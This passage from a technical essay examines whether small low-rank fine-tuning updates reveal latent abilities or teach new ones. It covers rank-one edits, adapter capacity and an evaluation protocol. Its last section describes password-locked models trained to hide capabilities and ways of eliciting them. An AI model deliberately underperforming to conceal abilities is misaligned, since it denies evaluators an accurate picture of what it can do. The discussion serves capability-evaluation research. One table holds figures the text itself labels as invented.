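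In their most convincing experiment, they first taught the model a skill in another form, such as multiplication written with an operator symbol, and then measured EDL on the target task. The task changed from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern, and the amount of information at which small adapters began to fail dropped by a factor of about 10 to 100. They knew the skill was latent because they had taught it to the model themselves.

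This shows that a latent skill can produce the elicitation pattern, but other things might too. In the model with K concepts, the peak comes at 1.79K examples. If a task involves only four new concepts, the peak comes after about seven examples, and an experimenter whose smallest dataset has ten will see only the decline after it. The pattern seems to depend on how much the model still has to learn rather than on whether it is learning something new. For example, a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed amount has 25 possible keys, so a model that can already shift letters needs fewer than 5 bits to learn which one to use, and the curve would look like elicitation even if the key were entirely new to the model.

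EDL also applies only to supervised training so far. Donoway and colleagues say that extending it to reinforcement learning will need further theory, so it can't yet be used to determine what changed in a model when reinforcement learning updated only thirteen parameters.

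## New mappings written by low-rank updates

Bit counts limit what a small update can contain, but they don't show whether a low-rank update can add something new or only strengthen what a model already does. It can add something new, because a rank-one update to a single matrix can make any chosen input produce any chosen output, whatever the matrix did before.

### Writing one association into a matrix

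Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs by W. To make one input k, called the key, produce a chosen output v, set

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which is v. The added matrix is a column times a row, so it has rank one. W can be random or all zeros, so v doesn't have to be latent in it.

The cost falls on other inputs. The output for an input x shifts by (v − Wk) times (k · x)/(k · k), so inputs at right angles to the key keep their old outputs, and the rest change in proportion to their overlap with it. For example, take k = (1, 1) and v = (0, 3):

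$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Input | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the key | (2, 1) | (0, 3) |
| (1, −1) | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 2) |

In two dimensions, a write leaves the layer's output unchanged only for inputs along the line at right angles to the key. A layer with 4,096 inputs has 4,095 independent directions at right angles to the key, so a write can do much less damage to existing mappings.

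The same algebra lets a rank-r update set the outputs for r independent keys exactly. The update can fit more than r examples if it only has to get their labels right. *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (2026) counts r(d + k − r) degrees of freedom in a rank-r change to a d by k matrix, and proves that the change can't fit every possible labelling when there are far more examples than degrees of freedom. A rank-one change to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 8,191 degrees of freedom.

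### Rank-one edits to facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a rank-one write to change what language models say about the world. Their method, ROME, has three steps:

1. Run the model on the subject's name, such as "Space Needle", after various short random texts. Average the activations inside a middle feed-forward layer at the name's last token, and use the result as the key.
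2. Use gradient descent to find an output vector for that layer that makes the model give the new answer, such as "Paris", with a penalty for changing what kind of thing the model takes the subject to be.
3. Write the pair into one matrix of that layer.

The write protects the inputs that are most common in practice:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

C summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. In the two-dimensional example, suppose C is diagonal with entries 9 and 1, so keys mostly lie along the first axis. The key still produces (0, 3), but the output for (1, 0) moves only from (2, 0) to (1.8, 0.2). In exchange, the output for the rarer input (0, 1) moves further, to (−1.8, 2.8).

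Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements, so that the model would be unlikely to favour the new answer before the edit. An edit succeeds if the model gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one after it. The true answer should remain more probable for neighbouring subjects, such as other Seattle landmarks when the edit changes the location of one.

| Model | Edit | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Neighbours still correct |
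|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 XL | Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J | None | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

These scores slightly overstate how robust the edits are. In GPT-2 XL, the false answer's probability was 98 percentage points higher than the true one's on the edited statement, but only 63 points higher on paraphrases. Volunteers also found ROME's text more consistent with the new fact, but somewhat less fluent, than text from a more constrained form of fine-tuning.

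The edits do spread beyond the wording used to make them. After an edit that made Pierre Curie's field medicine, GPT-2 XL described him as the inventor of the first vaccine. The model already had the concepts of Curie, medicine and vaccines, and the edit added a false link between them. Under the definition based on stored structure, the edit taught the model something, but very little. The test set has about 60 possible answers per type of fact, so choosing one takes around 6 bits. The rank-one update to GPT-2 XL contains 8,000 numbers.

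ROME changes one fact at a time and in one direction. Meng and colleagues point out that editing what the model says the Space Needle is doesn't change its answer when asked for Seattle's iconic landmark. Changing that answer needs a second edit. Some of them later developed a method that makes many edits at once. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied the rank-one write to Mamba, which isn't a transformer, so the technique doesn't depend on that architecture. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) uses ROME in a synthetic study of how editing one fact can disrupt a model's representations of others.

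### When an adapter can hold a whole network

Adapters on many layers can do far more than write single associations. Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, prove that LoRA can turn a frozen network into any smaller target network, if the rank is high enough. Both are fully connected ReLU networks of width D. The frozen one has L layers and the target has a smaller number, T, so each target layer gets a group of M = L/T frozen layers, rounded down. If Pᵢ is the product of the frozen matrices in group i, and W*ᵢ is the target's matrix, adapters of rank R can reproduce the target exactly when

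$$R \ge \max_i \frac{\operatorname{rank}(W^*_i - P_i)}{M}$$

The proof assumes that the inputs are bounded, that training can also change the biases, and that certain matrices are invertible. If all the weights of both networks are random, the invertibility condition holds with probability 1, and R = D/M is enough.

To see why the frozen weights can be random, take a group of two layers. Large biases first keep every ReLU unit active, as in the proof about normalisation parameters, so the two layers multiply their input by W₂W₁. The adapters must supply the difference E = W* − W₂W₁. Split E into E₁ + E₂, each with half its rank, and set

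$$\Delta_1 = W_2^{-1}E_1, \qquad \Delta_2 = E_2\,(W_1 + \Delta_1)^{-1}$$

Then (W₂ + Δ₂)(W₁ + Δ₁) = W₂W₁ + E₁ + E₂ = W*. The frozen matrices only need to be invertible, so that a change in one layer can pass through the other without loss. They don't have to contain any part of the target.

When the frozen network has random weights, the adapters have to contain the new mapping. To reproduce a target network with T layers of width D, they need about 2D²T parameters, twice as many as the target has. For example, a frozen random network with 40 layers of width 1,000 can reproduce any four-layer network of that width with rank-100 adapters, which have 8 million parameters to the target's 4 million. Zeng and Lee prove a similar result for transformers without skip connections. A random transformer can match another of the same size with adapters of rank D/2, but each adapter then has as many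 parameters as the matrix it modifies.

The theorem is therefore no objection to the thirteen-parameter result, and it is of little use at rank one. It guarantees an exact match at rank one only if there are at least D frozen layers for each target layer. At the width of Llama-3.1-8B, that is 4,096 layers, and the model has 32. But the threshold is sufficient, not necessary, so a task might need a much lower rank, especially if approximate answers will do or the frozen network is already close to the target.

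The sufficiency test needs a lower bound, a proof that no adapter of a given rank could do the task in a model without the ability. *How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?* (2026) proves lower bounds on a low-rank adapter's error in matching a target attention pattern. These bounds don't yet settle whether a model can do a task, because later parts of the network may amplify or cancel that error.

### What training finds

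Zeng and Lee prove that suitable adapters exist, but as *Rank-Accuracy Trade-off for LoRA* (2026) notes, they don't analyse any particular way of training them. In their experiments with small networks, gradient training reached a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁴ at ranks where the adapters from the proof reached 10⁻⁸. In transformers, raising the rank hardly improved the trained adapters, though the theorem guarantees a perfect solution at rank 8. At low ranks, trained adapters did better than those from the proof, so the proof doesn't always give the best possible adapter.

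The gap is much larger on real tasks. Zeng and Lee trained LoRA on RoBERTa-base with pretrained weights and with random ones:

| Task | Random, rank 2 | Random, rank 6 | Pretrained, rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 52.3% | 54.4% | 86.1% |
| SST-2 | 77.5% | 79.9% | 95.0% |
| MRPC | 69.1% | 69.6% | 89.2% |
| RTE | 54.2% | 54.2% | 78.0% |

Tripling the rank barely helped the random network, so rank probably wasn't the main obstacle. The experiment mostly used training settings that Hu and colleagues had chosen for pretrained models, so the random network might do better with different settings. Still, its accuracy on movie-review sentiment rose from chance to 77.5%, which shows that a random network can learn a crude version of a real task through a rank-two adapter.

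Theory suggests why pretrained models are easier to train. *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum* (Kim, Kim and Ryu, 2025) shows that LoRA training ends either at the best solution or at one with high rank and large weights. The result holds if full fine-tuning has a best solution of low rank and the loss is well behaved around it. These conditions are plausible when the pretrained model is already close to what the task needs, but much less so for a random network. *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for training that changes the model so little that its outputs respond almost linearly to the weights. For a task with one output, a rank of roughly the square root of twice the number of examples is then enough, which is about 45 for 1,000 examples.

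These results partly restore support for the second premise. Training may still fail to find an adapter that could encode a new ability, so low-rank fine-tuning is less likely to succeed in a model without the ability than the theorem alone would imply.

### Adapters trained on invented material

Training can certainly find adapters that hold arbitrary material. Tan and colleagues, whose capacity estimates came mostly from a tiny model, also trained rank-one adapters on pretrained Qwen2.5 models to memorise sequences of 64 random tokens:

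| Model | Trained parameters | Random sequences | Share of the information stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 550,000 | 800 | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 550,000 | 1,600 | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 550,000 | 3,200 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.15 million | 3,200 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.15 million | 6,400 | 51% |

No pretraining corpus could have contained these sequences, so a rank-one adapter can add something new. The type of training also matters a lot. Tan and colleagues planted random codes among 2,000 ordinary training questions and trained a rank-four adapter on them. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes and 60% in eight-digit ones. Reinforcement learning stored none, because the model rarely or never guessed a code correctly, leaving little or nothing to reinforce. Success after reinforcement learning is therefore better evidence that an ability was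 latent than the same success after supervised training, at least for answers the model would be unlikely to guess.

Invented rules more closely resemble the abilities that evaluators care about. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) trained adapters for Qwen3.5-4B on four made-up tasks: following a house format, calculating fees, applying a table of codes and sorting support tickets. It compared the adapters with instructions written by an AI agent from training examples. On the code table, an adapter trained on 32 examples scored 30.2%, while the model scored 99.9% with instructions written from the same examples. On the formatting, code and ticket tasks, instructions written from 400 examples did as well as an adapter trained on 2,000.

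The model could evidently follow such rules once either the adapter or the instructions supplied them. The adapter's 30.2% therefore reflects too little training data rather than an inability to apply the rule. The constant vectors that Gröger and colleagues used to teach models a letter cipher probably also worked by supplying a rule that the models could follow.

Intermediate steps can make a procedure much easier to teach. *Writing Weights or Training Them?* (2026) reports that a rank-one adapter with 676,416 parameters scored nearly perfectly on two spatial-reasoning tasks when its training solutions included those steps. It isn't clear how much of the skill was new, because most adapters started from a model the researchers had already modified for spatial reasoning.

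Larger adapters can apparently replace most of pretraining. In *A Little Rank Goes a Long Way*, Hazan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters on frozen random networks, ranging from digit classifiers to a 900-million-parameter transformer that predicts Wikipedia text. They report recovering 96% to 100% of fully trained performance across nine benchmarks. But they trained between 0.5% and 40% of the parameters, often including the token embeddings and output layer, so many of these updates were far larger than those researchers cite as evidence that a capability was already latent.

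### Whether breadth separates teaching from elicitation

A defender of the sufficiency test can accept these results and reply that the additions are narrow. A memorised code is useful for only one question, whereas an elicited skill should work on problems unlike the training examples. An evaluator could then tell elicitation from teaching by measuring how far the improvement generalises.

Memorisation fits this well. In Tan and colleagues' experiments on the tiny model, adapters trained on hundreds or thousands of random sequences saved less than a quarter of a bit out of 704 on each unseen sequence. In ordinary fine-tuning, low-rank adapters may memorise little. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) found that Llama 3.2 3B memorised almost no medical records at rank 4, but at rank 1,024 it memorised nearly half of those that appeared ten times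 in the data.

Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) offer evidence in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* that low-rank additions stay shallow even when the task has a general structure. They trained Qwen models on conversations that followed flowcharts, but didn't show the models the flowcharts. An AI judge then rated how well each model carried out the procedure with simulated customers, on a scale from 1 to 5.

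| Procedure | Steps | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 14 | 2.54 | 2.10 | 4.11 |
| Zoom support | 14 | 3.99 | 4.14 | 4.50 |
| Insurance claims | 55 | 1.90 | 2.10 | 4.47 |

On travel booking, the rank-32 adapter predicted the text of unseen conversations better than full fine-tuning did, so it seems to have learned the wording but not the procedure. But Dennis and colleagues tried only one learning rate for LoRA, and the travel score fell at rank 128, which suggests a training problem. A second judge gave the rank-32 travel adapter 3.64, compared with the first judge's 2.54, but still rated full fine-tuning higher.

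They argue that the procedures need high-rank updates, because the best rank-128 approximation would capture only 43% to 51% of full fine-tuning's change to the weights, measured by squared size. This doesn't follow, because full fine-tuning doesn't look for the lowest-rank update. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a model for sentiment, the highest rank of its updates was 749 with no penalty on large weights, 5 with a small penalty and 1 with a larger one.

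There are also reasons to expect some low-rank additions to be broad. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) studies a simplified transformer that infers rules from examples in its prompt, and proves that low-rank adapters can extend this ability to an entire new family of rules. The adapters on random networks also worked on unseen test data, although those networks had no stored abilities to elicit.

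So a narrow improvement is good evidence of memorisation, but a broad one doesn't show that the ability was latent. Breadth is more informative when the training examples couldn't have determined the test answers. If an adapter trained on the capitals of 100 countries makes a model name the capitals of 50 others, the model must already have stored most of them, because no rule predicts one country's capital from another's. Arithmetic and programming have rules that connect the training examples to the test answers, so broad transfer there could come from either elicitation or teaching.

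## New knowledge and continued pretraining, where low-rank adapters fall short

If low-rank updates can add new material to a model, the sufficiency test needs cases where they can't add enough. Two natural places to look are continued pretraining, where developers keep pretraining a finished model on billions of tokens of new text, and knowledge injection, where they fine-tune it on particular facts. Both are meant to teach the model something new, so a small update should do much worse than full fine-tuning. It does when there is a very large amount of new material, but a rank-one adapter can learn thousands of facts almost perfectly.

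### Code and mathematics in Llama-2-7B

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B separately on code and mathematics. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages. Instruction tuning used question-and-answer pairs, 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for maths, repeated up to 16 times. They put adapters of rank 16, 64 or 256 on every attention and feed-forward matrix, and searched for the best learning rate for both LoRA and full fine-tuning. They tested coding with HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems.

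| Training | Test | Best score, rank 256 | Best score, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining, code | HumanEval | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Continued pretraining, maths | GSM8K | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| Instruction tuning, code | HumanEval | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Instruction tuning, maths | GSM8K | 63.4% | 64.2% |

In continued pretraining, the gap between low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning grew with the amount of text. After 20 billion tokens of code, the rank-256 adapter scored about as well as full fine-tuning had after 4 billion. On maths, full fine-tuning passed the adapter's best score within 4 billion tokens. The maths result is more reliable, because the difference on code was four points on 164 problems, which could be noise.

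In instruction tuning, the rank needed depended on the subject. On code, rank 16 reached 35.8% and rank 64 reached 41.7% after four passes, well below the 49.8% of rank 256. On maths, rank 64 was enough to reach 62.4%. Biderman and colleagues suggest this is because maths problems in English are closer to what the model saw in pretraining. Rank 256 tied with full fine-tuning on code, but when they sampled more varied answers, full fine-tuning was ahead if the model had fewer than 64 attempts at each problem.

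Even the lower ranks matched full fine-tuning on a general mixture of chat and other tasks. The difference is also typically small on ordinary tasks. Ding and others, cited in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), found that LoRA averaged 1.96 points below full fine-tuning over more than 100 tasks. So the shortfall is largest where the model has the most to learn, as the sufficiency test requires.

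LoRA also damaged other abilities less than full fine-tuning did. Biderman and colleagues measured this with the average score on three tests of common sense and school science. After 20 billion tokens of code, the rank-256 model scored 61.7% and the fully fine-tuned one 54.5%. After the maths pages, the scores were almost level, at 61.6% and 61.3%. Learning less does not fully explain why LoRA forgets less, because on the coding instructions the rank-256 adapter learned as much as full fine-tuning and still forgot less. This agrees with the results of Shuttleworth and colleagues.

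Biderman and colleagues examined whether a low-rank update could have imitated full fine-tuning. They subtracted the old weights from the new ones and counted the directions needed to account for 90% of the difference. After 250 million tokens of code, the count was already 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter, and it rose with further training. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out a low-rank solution. Adding small random noise to a weight matrix produces a similar spread of directions, so much of the measured rank may have nothing to do with code.

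### What later experiments revised

Later experiments give the least support to LoRA's reported shortfall in instruction tuning. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA learned more slowly even when it eventually matched full fine-tuning, but in the Thinking Machines experiments it learned as fast on datasets of moderate size. Those experiments compared only losses, though, and two models with the same loss might still write programs of different quality.

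The two groups also disagree about α, a constant in the factor α/r that scales the adapter's output. Biderman and colleagues found that a rank-256 adapter did much better with α at 512 than at 32, whatever the learning rate. Thinking Machines kept α at 32 for every rank and still matched full fine-tuning. They show that adjusting the learning rates of A and B and the initial size of A can offset a change in α, so a search over a single learning rate may miss good settings.

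Other findings still hold, including that LoRA's best learning rate is higher than that of full fine-tuning and that attention-only adapters underperform. Thinking Machines also accept that LoRA falls behind full fine-tuning on datasets as large as those used in pretraining.

That last conclusion now needs a qualification. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, trained six models on 6 billion tokens of educational web pages collected after each model's knowledge cutoff, the date its pretraining data ended. They then asked true-or-false and multiple-choice questions about the news. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B on events after the cutoff, scored by F1, which here gives equal weight to each possible answer:

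| Model | F1 | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.484 | 0% |
| Rank 128 | 0.525 | 73% |
| Rank 256 | 0.534 | 89% |
| Full continued pretraining | 0.540 | 100% |

Öncel and colleagues conclude that LoRA matches full training at a sufficient rank. Retraining this model changed its score by 0.015, over a quarter of the whole gap, so the data can't establish a match. But they make it unlikely that LoRA at rank 256 falls far short of full training. The improvement also seems specific to recent events, since all four models scored between 0.530 and 0.537 on older news.

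The models probably had much less than 6 billion tokens of new material to learn, since only 30% to 40% of the web addresses in these collections were new, and the rest were repeat visits to pages that might not have changed. It's also unclear how much the models learned about particular events. Across all six, full training raised F1 by an average of 0.043 for news after the cutoff, and by 0.028 for news published after the last training page. No training page could have reported the events in that later news, so much of the gain may come from more current background knowledge.

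Researchers who teach models new languages often assume that this needs a higher rank. *Soro* (2026) adapted Google's Gemma 3 models to Tajik at ranks 128 and 64 because the model "must acquire new linguistic knowledge". *Adapting Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared ranks 8 and 16 for Bashkir using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Doubling the rank lowered perplexity from 3.85 to 3.79 for Mistral-7B, from 6.53 to 5.93 for GPT-2 medium, and from 129.55 to 8.98 for DeepSeek-7B. The paper explains the DeepSeek result by arguing that the model's tokeniser represents Cyrillic letters poorly and that rank 8 lacks the capacity to compensate. But such a high perplexity at rank 8 looks at least as much like the result of a failed training run, and repeating the run with other learning rates would help to decide between the two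 explanations.

### Three thousand facts at rank one

Pletenev and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 3,000 facts, such as the name of a member of the band Ashes of Ares. They took the facts from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer across several prompts. The adapter had rank one and modified only the feed-forward layers.

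| Facts taught | Recall | General knowledge (MMLU) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.7% | 38.2% |
| 10 | 100% | 61.5% | 30.5% |
| 100 | 98% | 66.3% | 30.4% |
| 500 | 100% | 64.9% | 29.0% |
| 3,000 | 98% | 57.9% | 29.4% |

Pletenev and colleagues did not compare the adapter with full fine-tuning, but full fine-tuning could have recalled at most 100% of the 3,000 facts. The untuned model scored zero on these facts by definition, so the adapter recovered at least 98% of any possible gap between the two. Under a sufficiency test, this result would imply that the model already knew nearly all of the facts.

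The adapter had ample room for the 3,000 answers. Its about 1.8 million parameters could store around 3.5 million bits at 2 bits each. If each answer takes 30 bits, enough to pick one possibility out of a billion, the answers take 90,000 bits in total, less than 3% of that capacity.

A few of the "unknown" facts probably were latent. After training on ten facts, the model reliably answered 111 questions it had previously always got wrong. At most ten of those were in the training set, and the untuned model had refused to answer about a fifth of the 111. The same training made it lose 409 facts it had always got right.

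Training on ten facts hurt MMLU more than training on a hundred did, so the damage doesn't measure how much the adapter stored. With so few examples, the model started giving certain answers too often. The untuned model declined to answer about 15% of the time, but most of the trained models almost never did. Adding ten paraphrases of each question raised recall of the 3,000 facts to 99% but cut MMLU to 44.1%. A learning rate that is too high can also cause such damage, so the damage alone doesn't show that the adapter taught the model something new.

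### Raising the rank without adding parameters

A higher rank gives an adapter more parameters as well as more directions, so a comparison of ranks can't separate the two. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MoRA*, kept the number of parameters fixed. For a matrix 4,096 wide, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 parameters. MoRA arranges the same number in a square matrix M, 256 by 256:

$$h = Wx + f_{\text{expand}}\big(M f_{\text{compress}}(x)\big)$$

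The compress function has no trained parameters. It shortens the input to 256 numbers, for example by adding up groups of entries, and the expand function restores the full length afterwards. The update can then have a rank of 256 instead of 8.

Jiang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to memorise 10,000 pairs of random 32-digit hexadecimal identifiers. Given one identifier, it had to produce the other. The table shows the percentage of characters the model got right as training went on.

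| Method | 300 steps | 500 steps | 700 steps | 900 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 42.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 9.9% | 10.0% | 10.7% | 54.2% |
| MoRA, same size as rank 8 | 10.1% | 15.7% | 87.4% | 100% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 9.9% | 70.6% | 100% | 100% |

They take this as evidence that low-rank updates have limited capacity to store new information. But the identifiers contain at most 1.28 million bits, and a rank-8 adapter on all the linear layers has about 20 million parameters, so it needed to store less than a tenth of a bit in each. Its accuracy was also rising fast when the measurements stopped, so the adapter was learning slowly rather than running out of capacity. The batches of 1,000 pairs may have slowed it, since LoRA has trouble with large batches.

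On realistic tasks, the advantage of MoRA varied. MMLU follows instruction tuning here, and the last two columns follow continued pretraining on biomedical and financial text:

| Method | MMLU | MATH | Biomedicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 51.3 | 20.1 | 56.4 | 69.6 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 51.5 | 15.1 | 52.3 | 64.0 |
| MoRA, same size as rank 8 | 51.5 | 15.4 | 53.3 | 67.1 |
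| LoRA, rank 256 | 50.8 | 19.9 | 54.1 | 67.3 |
| MoRA, same size as rank 256 | 51.4 | 19.2 | 55.4 | 68.7 |
| ReLoRA, rank 256 | not reported | 18.1 | 52.9 | 57.9 |

In finance, the small MoRA did about as well as a LoRA with 32 times as many parameters, so a shortage of parameters can't explain most of the rank-8 LoRA's shortfall. On MATH, switching from LoRA to MoRA at the same parameter count hardly helped, but adding parameters did. MoRA also trains one matrix instead of a product of two, which may be easier to optimise, so its successes don't prove that low rank was what limited LoRA.

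ReLoRA, the last row, raises the rank differently. Lialin, Muckatira and colleagues (2023), in *ReLoRA*, periodically add the adapter to the frozen weights and start a new one. After N rounds the total change is

$$\Delta W = B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + \cdots + B_NA_N$$

The sum of the N adapters in a ReLoRA run can have up to N times the rank of a single adapter. *Investigating ReLoRA* (2025) states that the sum has at least the rank of its highest-rank part, but it can have a lower rank because the parts can cancel. For the sufficiency test, a ReLoRA run counts as N adapters, however small each one is.

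Lialin and colleagues used ReLoRA at rank 128 to pretrain language models from random weights. They trained every weight for the first quarter to third of the run, which they call a warm start, before switching to ReLoRA.

| Model size | Full training | LoRA | LoRA after a warm start | ReLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 23.65 | 34.17 | 25.46 | 25.04 |
| 350 million | 18.66 | 57.11 | 19.73 | 19.32 |
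| 1.3 billion | 16.83 | not reported | 18.23 | 17.27 |

In the smallest model, the warm start removed 83% of LoRA's shortfall, and the restarts removed only another 4%. Restarts mattered more at 1.3 billion parameters, where they removed about two-thirds of the shortfall that remained after the warm start. Low-rank updates evidently work much better once training all the weights has put the network in a reasonable state, even though most of the model's language learning is still to come.

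### Three causes of a shortfall

An adapter may do worse than full fine-tuning because it has run out of storage or because training failed to use the storage it has. If the ability is absent from the model, the adapter has to hold the content itself, and it falls short only if that content is too large or too hard to learn. The absence alone doesn't cause a shortfall, as the 3,000 facts show.

An evaluator can separate these causes by varying the rank, the number of distinct examples and the length of training. The learning rate needs a new search in each condition, and full fine-tuning has to use the same examples. These invented figures show the gap recovered in four idealised cases:

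| Case | Rank 1, 1,000 examples | Rank 1, 100,000 examples | The same, trained ten times longer | Rank 64, 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent ability | 95% | 95% | 95% | 96% |
| New information that fills the adapter | 93% | 35% | 38% | 94% |
| Slow optimisation | 60% | 58% | 93% | 75% |
| A little new information | 95% | 95% | 95% | 96% |

If the adapter has too little storage capacity, more data widens the gap, longer training barely helps, and a higher rank closes it. Tan and colleagues observed a nearly full adapter directly. After a long run, a rank-16 adapter had stored 620,000 bits from 2,048 random sequences, the same amount from 4,096, and 653,000 bits from 8,192, so quadrupling the data added only 5%.

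Slow optimisation can look like a lack of capacity if the evaluator varies only the rank. In the experiment with random identifiers, rank 256 was far ahead of rank 8 for most of the run, though both had plenty of capacity. Extending the run separates the two explanations.

*Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* illustrates the problem with this kind of sweep. It trained adapters of rank 2 to 1,024 on invented phone books of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. Recall collapsed beyond a certain phone book size, which was larger at higher ranks, and the paper interprets this as a finite capacity set by rank. But every run had 1,500 steps of eight examples. If an entry takes about 25 tokens, training repeated each of the 40 entries in the smallest phone book 300 times, but each of the 800 in the largest only 15 times. Those 800 numbers contain about 27,000 bits, while a rank-two adapter for an 8-billion-parameter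 Llama has over 5 million parameters. The limit was therefore more likely training time than storage.

The same arithmetic helps explain Biderman and colleagues' results. Their adapters for Llama-2-7B have about 40, 160 and 640 million parameters, which can store roughly 80, 320 and 1,280 million bits at 2 bits each. Ordinary text carries about one bit per token, so 20 billion tokens carry far more than even the largest adapter can store. Most of those bits are unpredictable detail that neither adapters nor full fine-tuning need to keep, but limited storage is at least a plausible cause of the adapters' shortfall on that text. The coding instructions carry only 73 million bits. A rank-64 adapter can store about four times that, yet it scored eight points below full fine-tuning, so its shortfall probably came from optimisation.

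Limited storage also can't easily explain why LoRA did badly on the travel-booking procedure of Dennis and colleagues. Their training set had 1,912 conversations, which would contain around 10 million bits even at 5,000 tokens each. The rank-16 adapter has 13 million parameters, and it did about as badly as the rank-32 one. Dennis and colleagues argue that a different learning rate wouldn't help, because the adapter's loss on unseen conversations reached its minimum after three passes and then rose. But that rise shows overfitting, which a different learning rate might well change.

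### Why a pass is weaker evidence than a shortfall

A shortfall that grows with the data, persists with longer training and closes at a higher rank is good evidence that the model was learning a lot of new information. Success at low rank is much weaker evidence that the ability was already latent. In the table of invented figures, a latent ability and a small amount of new information give identical results, and varying the rank won't distinguish them.

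More data can sometimes show whether an adapter learned something from its training set. To test this for the rank-one adapter's 3,000 facts, one could keep adding facts until recall fell. If 30 bits per fact is about right, that would take more than 100,000 facts. The test works because each fact is separate, so it doesn't work for a rule such as a cipher, where 100,000 messages reveal no more about the key than the first few.

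## Running the whole test and stating a verdict

Each check described so far covers only one way that inferring a latent ability from a small update can go wrong, so an evaluator has to run all of them to reach a verdict. The order also matters, because a mistake in the baseline invalidates every later step.

### The protocol

1. Fix the task, the metric and the pass mark before training anything. A pass might mean recovering 90% of the gap, with a stated margin for noise. If the task is simple enough for a small update to teach, a pass could never show that the ability was latent.
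2. Normalise the format. Give the untuned model a good prompt and accept any clear answer. If it then does about as well as full fine-tuning, the ability was already on display and there is nothing hidden to find.
3. Tune full fine-tuning, and retrain with several seeds. Gains that keep growing over many thousands of varied examples count against latency.
4. Sweep the size of the update from a handful of numbers to a high-rank adapter, searching for the learning rate again at each size. A shortfall counts against latency if it widens with more data, survives longer training and closes at a higher rank.
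5. Run the same updates on an untrained network and, if possible, on an earlier checkpoint. Then run them on the pretrained model with scrambled labels. If the updates succeed in any of these controls, they may have enough capacity to teach the task.
6. Count the bits. If the update and its training signal could hold everything the task requires, the match with full fine-tuning is weak evidence of latency.
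7. Test the tuned model on held-out variants, including questions whose answers the training examples couldn't have determined. An improvement that disappears on these variants was probably memorised.

Some of these results, such as a shortfall that grows with the data, are evidence that the ability was missing. Others, such as success on an untrained network, only remove evidence that the ability was there.

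It isn't obvious how much help the prompt in the second step may give. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) count a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out without supplying the capability itself. For translating French words, they would allow a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator, but not one that contains a French dictionary.

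### Trying it on models with known hidden abilities

A protocol for finding latent abilities should work on models known to have them. Greenblatt and colleagues used password-locked models, which they trained to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained the password. They then tried to restore the hidden performance without the password.

For tasks with long answers, such as programs and worked maths solutions, a single good demonstration was often enough to restore most of the locked capability. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a one-letter answer carries little information. Training on one subject usually unlocked the others as well, even when each subject had its own password, which is the kind of transfer the protocol tests for.

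Other methods did worse, although the locked models certainly had the abilities. Training on demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama-7B, often left them far below their true level, however many demonstrations the researchers used. Reinforcement learning restored most of the performance in programming and in explaining mistakes in code. It did much worse in maths, because the locked model was imitating such a weak model that it rarely produced a correct solution to reinforce.

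Greenblatt and colleagues also trained the locked models on the weak model's own answers, which should have taught them nothing useful. Accuracy still rose slightly on two of the four tasks, though much less than it did with good demonstrations. Training can apparently weaken a lock without giving the model any information about the right answers, so the protocol needs a control with uninformative labels.

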